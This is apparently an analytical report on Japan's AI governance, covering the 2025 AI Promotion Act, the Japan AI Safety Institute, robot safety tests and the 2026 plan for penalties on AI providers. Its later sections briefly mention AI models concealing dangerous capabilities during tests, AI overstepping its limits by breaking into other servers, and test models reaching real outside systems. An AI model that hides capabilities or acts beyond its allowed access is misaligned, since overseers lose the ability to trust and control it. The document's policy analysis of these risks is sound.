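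It did not propose a law to fill this gap. It left the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks to the ministries responsible for security, and advised the government to study actual cases and consider new rules if existing ones proved inadequate. This is a poor way to deal with a danger whose first case could be a catastrophe, though it is reasonable for problems like biased recruitment software, where early cases can show what rules would help.

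The panel had reason to doubt that frontier models should be identified by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU had set its threshold at 10^25 operations and the Biden administration at 10^26, but developers had begun to build highly capable models with less computation, which a fixed threshold might miss. This is a reason to define frontier models better, not to exempt their developers from all duties.

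The council adopted the interim report on 26 December 2024, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told officials that day to prepare a bill quickly, Jiji Press reported. Donald Trump did not repeal the American reporting rules until 20 January 2025, so the repeal cannot have caused Japan's decision. His election in November may have influenced the discussion, but the panel had heard most of its witnesses before then.

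The panel did want a statute for one purpose, which was to get information from companies. The government needed that information to investigate AI and respond to accidents, and foreign companies provided much of the generative AI used in Japan. The panel argued that even a law without penalties would have some effect on companies, because it would set out their duties publicly.

### What the AI Promotion Act requires

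In its outline of the bill, the government argued that Japan was falling behind in AI and that its people were anxious about the technology. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. Nine percent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46 percent of Americans. Among Japanese respondents, 13 percent thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, and 77 percent thought AI needed regulation.

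The outline compares this 77 percent with lower figures from the United States, Germany and China. According to the study group, Japan ranked only in the middle of the full survey of 17 countries. It ranked last, however, in confidence in existing law. These figures support some kind of new law, but they do not show that the public wanted one without penalties.

The upper house passed the bill on 28 May 2025, as The Japan News reported in *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). According to the Cabinet Office, most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the rest, including the part on the new strategy headquarters, took effect on 1 September.

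As the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) points out, only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, really concerns companies. It covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in business. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), these companies are to "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Universities and citizens only have to endeavor to cooperate.

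Lawyers describe companies' duty to cooperate under the AI Promotion Act differently. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, calls it a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts. *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, by the law firm White & Case, says companies must "comply with" government policies. The official wording falls between these two readings. It requires companies to cooperate, but the Act does not define cooperation or set any consequence for refusing.

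Two other articles set out the government's duties on risks. Under Article 13, it must write guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it collects information on AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and considers countermeasures. It then gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

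| | Draft of February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of foundation models | All that develop, provide or use AI in business |
| Main duty | Seven safety measures and regular reports | Cooperate with government measures |
| Investigation | Compulsory reports and inspections | Collect information and analyse cases |
| Response | Demand corrections | Guide or advise |
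| Penalties | Fines or criminal penalties | None |

Guidance under Article 16 is administrative guidance in the traditional sense. Officials can now cite a duty in the new Act when they make a request, but the limits in the Administrative Procedure Act still apply.

### After a serious incident

Suppose criminals use a foreign company's AI model to break into several Japanese regional banks. Under the Act, the government could respond as follows:

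1. Officials hear of the attack from the banks, the police or the press. The developer has no duty under the Act to report it.
2. They ask the developer how the criminals got round its safeguards, citing its duty to cooperate. Under Article 25, the strategy headquarters can also ask for help when it finds this "particularly necessary". If the developer has a Japanese branch, officials can approach that, as the study group suggested.
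3. They analyse the case under Article 16. They may have only what the banks, the police and the developer choose to give them, because the Act does not let them enter the developer's offices or seize its records.
4. They advise the developer, for example, to strengthen a safeguard or suspend a feature until it has done so.
5. They tell the public what they have found and warn other users. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese news reports that the government would probably be able to name the company in a serious case, though the Act does not mention this.

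If the developer refuses to change its model, the Act gives the government no further powers. Officials cannot fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model from Japan.

Other laws would still apply. The police could pursue the criminals for unauthorised access to computers, and financial regulators could make the banks improve their security. If personal data leaked, the data protection authority could investigate. But these laws mostly affect the attackers and victims, not the company best placed to prevent the next attack. The government could propose a new law, since Article 10 requires it to take whatever legislative measures its AI policy needs, but this would come too late to help the banks.

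### The Diet's reservations

The committees that examined the bill in both houses noticed this weakness and attached resolutions, which tell the government what the committees expect but are not legally binding.

In its resolution of 24 April 2025, the lower house committee asked officials not to place excessive burdens on companies or demand too much disclosure. It also told them to look for effective measures against companies that ignore guidance on matters that could cause serious harm. The upper house committee's resolution of 27 May extended this to foreign companies. Both committees wanted the government to consider risk-based regulation if new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

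The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures. It sets no deadline, so the requirement's force depends on whether ministers want a review. Still, the government had official reasons to reconsider penalties from the start, and in 2026 it added the problem of companies that refuse to cooperate to its case for penalties.

Both committees also said AI development should follow the Social Principles of 2019 and called for research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and goals. Neither mentioned robots. The word *kyosei* (coexistence) appears once in the upper house resolution, in an item on data centres' relations with their neighbours.

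### The headquarters and the first Basic Plan

Most of the Act concerns the government itself. The prime minister chairs the new AI Strategic Headquarters, and every other minister belongs to it. White & Case describes two bodies below it, a council of about 40 officials and a team of academic experts. The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents and explanations. This could reduce the rivalry between ministries that CSIS blamed for Japan's repeated changes of AI strategy. The headquarters still needs staff, and the upper house committee wanted its secretariat to recruit AI experts from the private sector.

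On 19 December 2025 the headquarters adopted the guideline that Article 13 requires. The guideline, which also covers foreign companies, recommends that companies match their precautions to the risk, involve the people affected, manage AI throughout its life cycle and respond quickly to change. Much of this advice was already in the AI Guidelines for Business, and both documents are voluntary.

The Cabinet approved the first Basic Plan four days later. In it, the government describes Japan as behind other countries in investment and in everyday use of AI, and hopes that its reputation for reliability will help it compete through "trustworthy AI". The plan's four policies are to speed up the use of AI, strengthen Japanese development, lead in AI governance and adapt society to AI. Its more concrete measures include an AI platform for civil servants and better sharing of data in medicine, education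 and construction. The plan requires a review at least once a year, and the Cabinet adopted a second plan in July 2026.

The draft budget for fiscal 2026 is a better guide to the government's priorities. According to White & Case, it contained 502.7 billion yen for AI, divided among the four policies. Strengthening Japanese development received 455.9 billion yen, of which 387.3 billion was for a model to run AI robots and other physical AI. Governance received 1.1 billion yen, or about 0.2 percent of the total. That would not pay for much of the expensive computing and expertise needed to test frontier models, though governance does not need as much money as development, since writing guidelines costs much less than training models.

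### Was the Act too weak?

The Future of Privacy Forum calls the Act an "innovation-first" law. It grants that the Act may look "toothless" beside the EU's, but argues that Japanese companies value their reputations so highly that public criticism could deter them. White & Case stresses that the Act is a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets basic policies and leaves details for later. On this view, the absence of penalties in 2025 was not necessarily permanent, because the government could add specific laws once it knew more.

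The argument about reputation is convincing for large Japanese companies such as the mobile carriers, which also needed radio spectrum from the government. A foreign developer that sells its services online needs much less from Japanese ministries. Some of these developers care about government contracts or a Tokyo office, but the companies that matter most in an emergency could be those that want neither.

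South Korea chose a middle course between Japan and the EU. Its AI law, passed in December 2024, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy, and for generative AI. Officials can issue corrective orders and impose fines of up to 30 million won, about $21,000. In the EU, the highest fines are 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Korean fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, so the more important difference from Japan is the power to issue orders. Even so, a developer willing to pay such small fines might ignore the orders too.

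The Act is easiest to defend as a first step. It gave the government a duty to investigate AI, a central body to act on the results and a reason to ask companies for help. But the February 2024 drafters had pointed out that a developer in a crisis will first answer the governments that can punish it, and the Act did nothing about this weakness.

### An institute without powers of its own

The government relies largely on the Japan AI Safety Institute for expertise on frontier models. According to the institute, ten ministries and five public bodies set it up in February 2024. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under METI, and was one of the first such institutes after those of Britain and the United States.

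The AI Promotion Act does not mention the Japan AI Safety Institute. The institute's official role is to support the government and collect knowledge about AI safety, and it cannot demand access to a model, order a test or stop a release. The agency that houses it has a legal basis for investigating security flaws in software and publishing what companies or users should do about them. In a May 2024 paper, the AI Strategy Team proposed considering a similar arrangement for AI safety, but the Act does not include one.

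In its first two years, the institute worked mainly on methods that companies could use themselves. One of its guides explains what to examine in a safety evaluation, and another explains red-teaming. The *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) describes a task force that the institute set up in October 2025 to improve its safety evaluation environment and find ways to use it. Such tools are useful to a Japanese company that builds a service on someone else's model, but they do not give the government an independent view of a new frontier model.

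The institute's memorandum of 29 October 2025 with Anthropic also concerns methods. According to the institute's announcement, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two will exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the memorandum in Tokyo while opening an office there, and the company described the aim as shared evaluation standards in *Opening our Tokyo office*. The institute's announcement does not promise access to unreleased models.

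The American institute had obtained access to developers' models more than a year earlier. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research and testing. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST, its parent agency, called these agreements the first of their kind. The companies agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release, according to the Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. These agreements were voluntary too, so the Japanese institute's lack of legal powers does not fully explain Japan's position. A developer also needs to believe that an institute has the staff to find something useful in the short time before release.

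As of early 2026, there seems to be no public record of the Japan AISI testing a frontier model before its release. An LDP committee's urgent proposal of 19 December 2025 strongly suggests that it had not. The committee's goal was for developers worldwide to ask the institute to evaluate their models before announcing them. It expected the institute to rely on other public agencies and private organisations at first and build its own technical capacity later. It also wanted more cooperation agreements with leading developers and a stronger ability to evaluate cybersecurity.

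The institute had about 30 staff at the time. The committee took Britain's institute as its benchmark and wanted to reach 60 quickly, starting with money from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. It made several other requests:

- Every ministry should send staff to the institute, and those most involved in digital policy should send several.
- The institute should be able to hire experts itself and pay them more than civil servants.
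- The Cabinet Office should supervise it together with METI, and both should provide steady funding.

The request about pay is probably the most important, because the institute competes for experts with the companies whose models it hopes to test. Staff on loan from the ministries would help spread knowledge of AI safety through the government, but the Cabinet Office's experience suggests that officials on short transfers cannot build the same expertise as permanent staff. Even with 60 good evaluators, the institute would test only the models that developers chose to submit.

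### Robots that serve coffee and refuse orders

The institute has gone further in robotics, where Japan had decades of experience. Its robotics subgroup presented its work in January 2026 in *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field*. The subgroup's leader, Yoshihiro Nakabo, has worked on the safety of care, service and industrial robots at a national research institute since 2005, and chairs working groups that write international standards, including one on robotics. Members include Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, as well as Panasonic and Fujitsu, which both built next-generation robots in the 2000s. The subgroup meets jointly with a group from the Robot Revolution Initiative, the council of companies and researchers that grew out of the government's 2015 robot strategy.

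This is the clearest case so far of people and institutions from robot safety working inside Japan's AI policy. However, the subgroup started too late to influence the principles of 2016 to 2019, and nothing suggests that it contributed to the AI Promotion Act. An institute in any country would have looked for robot experts if it wanted to evaluate robots.

The subgroup adds psychological and social risks to the familiar physical ones, such as collisions and electric shocks. A robot that talks can frighten or threaten someone, which the subgroup calls a psychological risk. Social risks include discrimination and the spread of false information. Padding an arm or fitting a stop button would not reduce either kind of risk, so the subgroup wants additional guidelines for safe design.

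Its first test case is a robot that takes orders in a café, with trials at a Kawasaki centre. The evaluators want to know whether the robot recognises from its camera that a guest is a child and refrains from recommending alcohol, and how it responds when a guest asks for 100 cups. A robot could carry out this order without a mechanical fault and still cause trouble, like the household robot that brings pills to a visiting child. The proposed remedy is a set of "guardrails" that check the robot's output before it speaks or acts.

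In the second case, one person remotely supervises ten small self-driving vehicles indoors and outdoors, and AI helps spot problems. The evaluators plan to study the operator's work and the system's logs. An operator who can easily supervise one vehicle may react too late when two of the ten need help at once, and the AI then has to select which one to show first.

The subgroup has not yet decided how much of the safety work the manufacturer, the service provider and the café should each be responsible for. METI's 2007 guidelines relied on the manufacturer, but Nakabo's group writes that manufacturers cannot fully control the risks of AI, and that AI, unlike humans, cannot take responsibility.

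## The move towards binding duties for advanced AI, 2026

The government had already decided to revise the Basic Plan when the robotics subgroup presented its café robot in January 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for the revision on 19 December 2025, four days before the Cabinet approved the first version. She wanted the new plan by the summer, with investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's April 2026 discussion paper, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* ("Towards revising the AI Basic Plan").

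Officials divided the work into six themes. Working groups discussed institutional reform at four meetings in February and March, and strengthening Japan AISI at three. "Reform" could just as well mean removing rules that slowed the use of AI as adding new ones, so these discussions do not show that ministers were already planning penalties.

### Cyberattacks and a hurried second plan

In June the government published a draft of the new plan that stressed the growing risk of cyberattacks using AI. Officials had in mind advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a Jiji Press story in Japan Herald. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps engineers repair them, but it also helps criminals exploit them first. The government still planned to respond by cooperating with foreign agencies and AI developers, and it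 also wanted to support technology for detecting AI-generated content.

Companies had less than a week to comment on the draft. In its reply of 23 June, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* ("Opinion on the draft AI Basic Plan"), the business federation Japan Association of New Economy asked for about a month. It accepted that the law did not require a consultation in this case, but pointed out that the government had similarly rushed the December 2025 guideline. The complaint is fair, because a government that relies on companies' goodwill needs to give them time to say what they can do.

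The Cabinet adopted the second plan in July. It commits the government to measuring progress against benchmarks, and officials expect a third plan around June 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

### Companies that did not cooperate

The AI Promotion Act relies on cooperation, but a Cabinet Office working group disclosed in a draft of 18 November that some companies had not cooperated with a state investigation, 日本時事新聞 reported. The government carried out the investigation under Article 16, which covers collecting information and giving guidance. The working group did not name the companies or describe what officials had asked them.

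The refusals meet the study group's 2025 test for new law, at least for the supply of information, where voluntary action was not enough. They also weaken the argument that concern for reputation makes penalties unnecessary. But without details it is hard to judge how badly cooperation failed. A refusal by one obscure developer would matter much less than several refusals by companies with millions of Japanese users. It is also unclear whether officials threatened to name the companies before concluding that they needed stronger powers.

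Members of the working group were also concerned that Article 16 deals with infringements that have already happened. Some doubted whether officials could use it to demand a report when harm was only likely.

### A review inside a growth strategy

The review of the Act began as part of a campaign to spread AI. On 1 October 2026, Takaichi called the use of high-performance AI in society indispensable to Japan's growth strategy and asked three ministers for plans by the end of the year. A new council under the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, met on 22 October and listed the review among five issues. The others included whether AI may do work reserved for licensed professions and how the law should treat contracts made by AI agents. 日本時事新聞 reported that the council was also collecting companies' complaints about obstructive rules and expected to work out stronger AI governance only after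 the New Year.

Officials worried that Japan was using too little AI. On 26 October they showed the government's expert panel on AI strategy a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers. In information and communications, 46.8 percent said their workplace had introduced generative AI or was trying it out. In medicine and care the figure was 8.9 percent, the lowest of the nine industries listed. Two decades earlier, METI had expected robots to relieve the labour shortage in medicine and care, among other fields. The survey figures help explain why the drafters of the new rules repeatedly said they did not want to discourage ordinary companies from using AI.

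The expert panel assigned the review to a seven-member working group chaired by George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo. The other members are the law professor Naoto Ikegai, the computer scientist Naoaki Okazaki, the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, Yosuke Okada of the AI company ABEJA, and Miho Naganuma of the business federation Keidanren.

Ikegai, Tonomura and Atsushi Okada were three of the five people who wrote the February 2024 draft law for frontier models. Their involvement in the new proposal is strong evidence of a link to that draft, but not to robot policy. None of the seven holds a post in robotics.

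### What the members wanted and feared

The working group first met on 28 October. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the members that debating whether to tighten or relax regulation was no longer enough. The published minutes do not attribute remarks to speakers, but 日本時事新聞 describes the range of opinion.

Some members thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. They also noted that the statutes for particular industries mostly apply when someone uses a product, so nothing covers a developer that is still building or experimenting with a model.

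Others worried about regulating too much. Privacy law and industry statutes already cover many problems, and they did not want the AI Act to take over every risk involving AI. They also argued that companies unsure whether a rule applied to them would hold back to be safe. And if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, they would burden Japanese companies while foreign developers carried on as before.

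The members also listed stronger measures for discussion. They asked whether the state should be able to issue emergency orders when public safety was at stake, and whether it should punish some conduct directly, without first asking a company to change it.

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed limiting the new law to one of four combinations:

| | Specific severe risks | Other risks |
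|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain capability | Binding rules needed | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

Under this scheme, a bank that used a powerful model to assess loan applications unfairly would still come under existing law and guidance, because discrimination is not one of the specific risks. A small model that wrote crude phishing emails would also fall outside the new rules. Soft law, including the AI Guidelines for Business, would therefore remain the usual approach to AI in Japan. A separate working group is revising the list of risks in those guidelines.

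Officials also wanted to begin with the companies that provide AI services. They thought criminal law and industry statutes could deal with most people who misuse AI, while little in the law covered providers. Their draft consisted of a duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties.

Takaichi had already told an international conference on AI security, hosted by France on 9 November, that Japan would review its AI Act and related rules. In 2016 she had proposed controllability to the G7 as a voluntary principle. A week after the meeting of 11 November, the working group included unexpected behaviour by AI among the risks that providers would be legally required to guard against.

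### Three companies on the bill

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November. OpenAI and the Japanese developer Sakana AI kept their papers confidential, and NTT, Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions allowed publication.

Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models, with binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept each other's requirements, so that a developer could evaluate a model once and write one report for all of them. Anthropic suggested that a report under the Hiroshima Process should count towards the legal duty. That would give the G7 framework some legal weight in Japan for the first time, but it would also require someone to check the reports.

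Google advised against a rigid approach and asked Japan not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in the country, and made part of the existing system for reporting cyber incidents. It thought safety standards should apply to every provider, whatever its size or country, including providers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

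SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, was mainly concerned that domestic firms would carry an unequal burden if the rules did not apply to services run from abroad. It also wanted the state to request only the information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

Each position fits the company's interests. Anthropic's proposal would bind competitors to practices that Anthropic says it supports, and a single report for many countries would save it work. Google offers many AI services and would benefit from minimal duties before release. A smaller Japanese company has good reason to fear rules that only it has to obey. Even so, the study group had worried in 2025 that new duties would make companies hold back, and at least one leading developer was now asking for them. It wanted more than the government eventually proposed, since the draft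 of 18 November contains no six-monthly reports.

### The draft of 18 November

The working group did not meet in person for its third session. Members considered a draft outline that officials circulated on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞, it lists five things for the statute to contain:

- Safety measures. Providers must protect people from the risks of their AI.
- Reports. Providers must tell the state about serious harm, and must answer when the state asks for information.
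- Recommendations and orders. The state may tell a provider to improve its safety measures, first by recommendation and then by order.
- Penalties. These apply to breaches of the duty to report and of orders.
- A larger role for the Japan AISI.

If providers must report serious harm, officials no longer have to rely on victims or the press to learn of it. The power to ask questions lets officials investigate before any harm occurs, the stage at which Article 16 is weakest. However, the duty to report begins only with serious harm, so if a provider's staff stop a dangerous misuse just in time, officials may never learn of it unless they happen to ask.

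The working group also added the Japan AISI, which did not appear in the four-part draft a week earlier. It noted that the institute already evaluates the safety of AI models, but did not explain how far its role should grow. The addition matters because someone must decide whether a provider's safeguards are adequate before the state can tell it to improve them, and officials without technical help would have to rely on the provider's own account. The institute would need staff to test the models and access to them, but the draft does not specify whether the power to demand information includes that access.

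Much of the draft limits the new powers. The group wrote that regulating the development or use of AI as such would not be appropriate, and that Japan did not need to change its policy of promoting AI. It confined the law to risks that existing statutes cannot handle because the risks are unknown or the harm could be unprecedented in scale. It wanted the rules to match those of other countries, protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate paperwork. The companies had asked for many of the same things.

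Most of the duties would probably not apply to a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. The working group thought it reasonable for the provider further up the supply chain to take the safety measures, and warned against automatically placing the same duties on everyone further down. In the earlier example of software that helps doctors find tumours, the American developer of the underlying model would have to prevent its use in cyberattacks, while the Japanese supplier might have no new duties. This is sensible because the supplier cannot see how the model works inside. Yosuke Okada had told the expert panel in October that companies using outside AI services cannot verify what happens within them, 日本時事新聞 reported.

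### How the "indirect" penalty works

The working group calls its penalty "indirect" because it does not attach to anything a company does in developing or using AI. The state could punish a provider only for refusing to report or for failing to do what officials tell it. Suppose again that criminals use a foreign company's model to break into several regional banks. The proposed law would work roughly as follows:

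1. The provider reports the attack to the government, if the harm is serious enough. The present Act allows it to stay silent.
2. Officials ask how the criminals got round the safeguards. The provider has to answer or face a penalty.
3. If officials find the safeguards inadequate, they recommend a change, for instance blocking a type of request.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, they order the change.
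5. If it disobeys the order, the state can impose a penalty.

The provider would not face a penalty under this law for having had weak safeguards on the day of the attack. If it cooperated from then on, it would pay no penalty however much the banks had lost, although the banks might still sue.

The draft is unclear about which failures to report would be penalized. The working group's explanation describes penalties for companies that do not respond to requests for a report, but its list of provisions applies the penalty to breaches of the duty to report in general. A provider that hid an incident might therefore break the law at once, or only after officials had found out and asked about it. The difference matters because officials cannot ask about an incident they do not know about.

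Indirect penalties have an advantage in a field that changes quickly. A criminal offence has to be precise enough for people to know in advance what is forbidden, and nobody can yet write a precise legal definition of an adequately safe model. With an order, officials can tell a company exactly what to change before any penalty applies. This also addresses the members' fear that vague rules would make companies overcautious.

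The disadvantage is that providers have less incentive to be careful beforehand. A provider in a hurry could release a model with poor safeguards and wait to see whether the state objected. The model also stays available while each step is carried out. That delay may be acceptable for a flaw that criminals exploit slowly, but not for one that lets them attack hospitals the same night. The emergency orders that members discussed in October would help, but they are not among the five items in the November draft.

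The AI proposal falls between Japan's two sets of robot rules in strictness. METI's guidelines had no penalty, while under the factory ordinance an employer can be prosecuted without first disobeying an official. As with administrative guidance, officials would still begin with a request, but a company could no longer refuse indefinitely.

### The outline of 27 November

The government settled the outline of the bill on 27 November, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The Chinese site IT之家 relayed a more detailed Kyodo News report as *日本拟修改人工智能法：要求企业防范AI失控，违者将受处罚* (2026).

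According to Kyodo, a provider would have to make its AI refuse questions that could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It would also have to prevent the AI from overstepping its limits, for example by unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers. The second duty concerns a model that acts wrongly without a criminal directing it. A provider can train a model to refuse certain questions and test how often it does, but foreseeing every way an autonomous system might go wrong is much harder. Weng, Chen and Sun described this difficulty for household robots in 2009.

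Kyodo also reported that people who use AI would face no penalties, and that the state would first issue a recommendation, then an order, and then a penalty. The sequence was less clear in the draft of 18 November, where the working group also mentioned penalties for ignoring a recommendation.

The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. The Jiji and Kyodo reports give no figures, and the draft of 18 November set neither the type of penalty nor a maximum. The numbers are plausible, since Japan's privacy law has the same maximums for disobeying an order, but no official paper or major news outlet seems to have confirmed them.

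Faisal mentions several other powers, which call for the same caution as the fines but would matter at least as much. Officials could inspect companies' premises, publicly name those that ignore recommendations or orders, and punish false reports. The Japan AISI would assess how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. Providers of AI that can carry out cyberattacks would have to verify who their users are. If the final bill contains these provisions, it will restore much of what the February 2024 draft proposed.

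As in South Korea, the order could affect a large developer more than the fine, particularly if officials publicised it. A bank or a ministry would find it hard to keep buying from a company openly defying the Japanese government. The threat of prison would frighten managers in Japan, but a company with no staff there could ignore it.

### What the government has not decided

The working group has not decided how capable an AI model must be for the duties to apply. It wants to cover AI that could play a central part in causing serious harm, and to consider exempting specialised services whose design makes them less dangerous. In October, members shared the 2025 study group's doubts about thresholds based on training computation, and suggested measuring capabilities as well. This would match the threshold more closely to the danger, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether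 the law applied to it, which would give the Japan AISI a large task.

A second criterion is use in Japan. The group wants to cover any service that people in Japan use "to a certain extent", including services from abroad, so that a provider can recognise that it has duties there. Kyodo describes this threshold as a certain number of users. Such a criterion is better suited to protecting consumers than to preventing terrorism, because a new model has few users on its first day and a criminal group needs only one account. If the government sets the number high, a small provider could offer a dangerous model in Japan without being covered by the law.

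The members were concerned in October about enforcing the rules against foreign companies, as was SB Intuitions in November. In the draft, the group wrote that foreign services should naturally come under the rules, but did not explain how Japan would make a company abroad comply. Kyodo reported on 11 November that the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem. Such companies are the least likely to keep an office or assets in Japan.

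The draft is even harder to apply to open-weight models, because it addresses whoever provides an AI service, and a developer that publishes a model's weights may provide no service in Japan. People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't withdraw it or repair its safeguards. Members also raised the case of a model whose developer is unknown. There is then no provider further up the chain to take the safety measures, so the draft's reason for sparing the companies below no longer holds. The government could make any company that offers such a model to the public responsible for it, but this would burden some of the small Japanese businesses it wants to protect.

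On the day of the outline, another government council began reviewing the rules on AI in the licensed professions and on self-driving taxis. It plans to report around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026). The penalties for advanced AI are therefore part of a programme mostly meant to get more people to use AI.

The government has not given a firm date for the bill. Jiji reported that the government wants to finish the text early, and Faisal expects the bill in the Diet's ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January. Ministers can still weaken the bill before then, as happened with the February 2024 draft.

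## What voluntary cooperation can and cannot do about frontier risks

METI could leave much of the safety of next-generation robots to manufacturers because the machines were fairly easy to contain. A few well-known companies, mostly Japanese, made robots that each did one job in one place. Someone nearby could usually switch a robot off, and an accident would probably injure only one person. Frontier models share some of these features but lack most of the ones that limit damage.

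### From the patient lift to the frontier model

| Condition | Patient-lifting robot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Known maker | Yes | Yes for the large services, not always for open-weight models |
| Maker in Japan | Usually | Rarely |
| Limited use | Moves a patient from bed to chair | Almost any task on a computer |
| Harm close to the machine | A patient or nurse | Possibly thousands of people in several countries |
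| Someone can stop it | A nurse | The provider, unless others have the weights |
| Time to learn from small accidents | Usually | Uncertain |

Frontier AI largely meets the first condition. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so officials know whom to contact, as they did with the mobile carriers. But a developer in California needs much less from the Japanese government than the carriers did.

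The provider of an online service can also switch off a model for every customer at once, which a robot maker could not do with patient lifts already in hospitals. Switching off the service does not help if the developer has published the weights or a thief has copied them. Hospitals and banks may also rely on the model by the time the provider acts, so switching it off would do harm too, just as pressing the stop button on a lift can leave a patient hanging in the air.

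Whether developers will have time to learn is the hardest condition to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives several reasons why they may not be able to learn from accidents as airlines and nuclear plant operators did. Some harms could be irreversible or global, capabilities may improve faster than safeguards, and a model might conceal a dangerous capability during a test. Competition also adds pressure to release a model before anyone has understood the last one. But most misuse of AI so far has been on a smaller scale, and developers can learn from that.

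Two other circumstances made voluntary robot rules look better than they otherwise might have. Companies sold few of these robots, so the guidelines were never seriously tested. Manufacturers were also subject to the Product Liability Act, which generally covers physical goods but not software delivered over the internet.

### A dangerous capability under five sets of rules

Suppose an American developer tests a new model six weeks before its planned release and finds that it can break into well-defended company networks with little human help. The developer already has customers in Japan. The table shows what would happen under each of Japan's main approaches, including the robot guidelines if someone applied their method to a model.

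| Rules | What the developer should or must do | Who in Japan would learn of it before release | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot guidelines, 2007 | Reduce the danger by design, add safeguards, then warn users | Nobody | The developer |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Assess the risk, decide whether to go ahead, keep records | Business customers, if the developer tells them | The developer |
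| Hiroshima code | Test the model, protect the weights, share information | Whoever the developer chooses to tell | The developer |
| AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Cooperate with the government | Officials, if they ask and it answers | The developer |
| Outline of November 2026 | Take safety measures, answer questions, report serious harm | Officials, if the law already applies and they ask | The developer, and possibly officials through an order |

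The robot method would give the developer the clearest instructions. The developer would have to start with the model itself, for instance by training it without material on attack techniques. It would then add safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests and checking who the users are, and finally put a warning in the terms of use. But a bank needs the same attack skills to find flaws in its own network, so removing the danger could also remove much of the model's value.

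The method also depends on numbers that nobody has. In the formula that Tokyo's robot reviewers borrowed from American negligence law, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. If a wave of attacks would cost 1 trillion yen and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the developer should spend up to 1 billion yen on preventing it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the limit falls to 10 million yen. Developers have no accident record to help them choose between these estimates, and the company making the choice would bear only part of the loss.

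The developer could satisfy the Hiroshima code by briefing the American government and publishing a general statement some months later. The AI Guidelines for Business add little here.

Under the AI Promotion Act, Japanese officials could ask the developer about the model, but they would first need to suspect a problem.

The 2026 outline improves on this mainly after release, when officials could order better safeguards. Before release, much depends on details that are still open, because the law is meant for services with a certain number of users in Japan and an unreleased model has none. The government could solve this by applying the duties to a company once any of its services passes the threshold. In early November, officials had not yet decided how to regulate each of research, development and the provision of services, according to 日本時事新聞. Duties before release, which Google opposed,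 would be the most useful in this case.

### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

These incidents support part of the case for voluntary cooperation. No Japanese law required the companies to disclose them, and other developers could learn from them before something worse happened. But the companies decided what to publish and when, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed.

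The incidents also expose a weakness in testing in a closed space first, an idea that Japan applied to both robots and AI. MIC's panel recommended it to AI developers in its 2017 guidelines. A robot in a fenced-off test area stays there unless it breaks the fence, and people can see whether the fence is standing. With software, one wrong setting can open the space without anyone noticing, so the developer needs evidence that the space is closed as well as a rule to test there.

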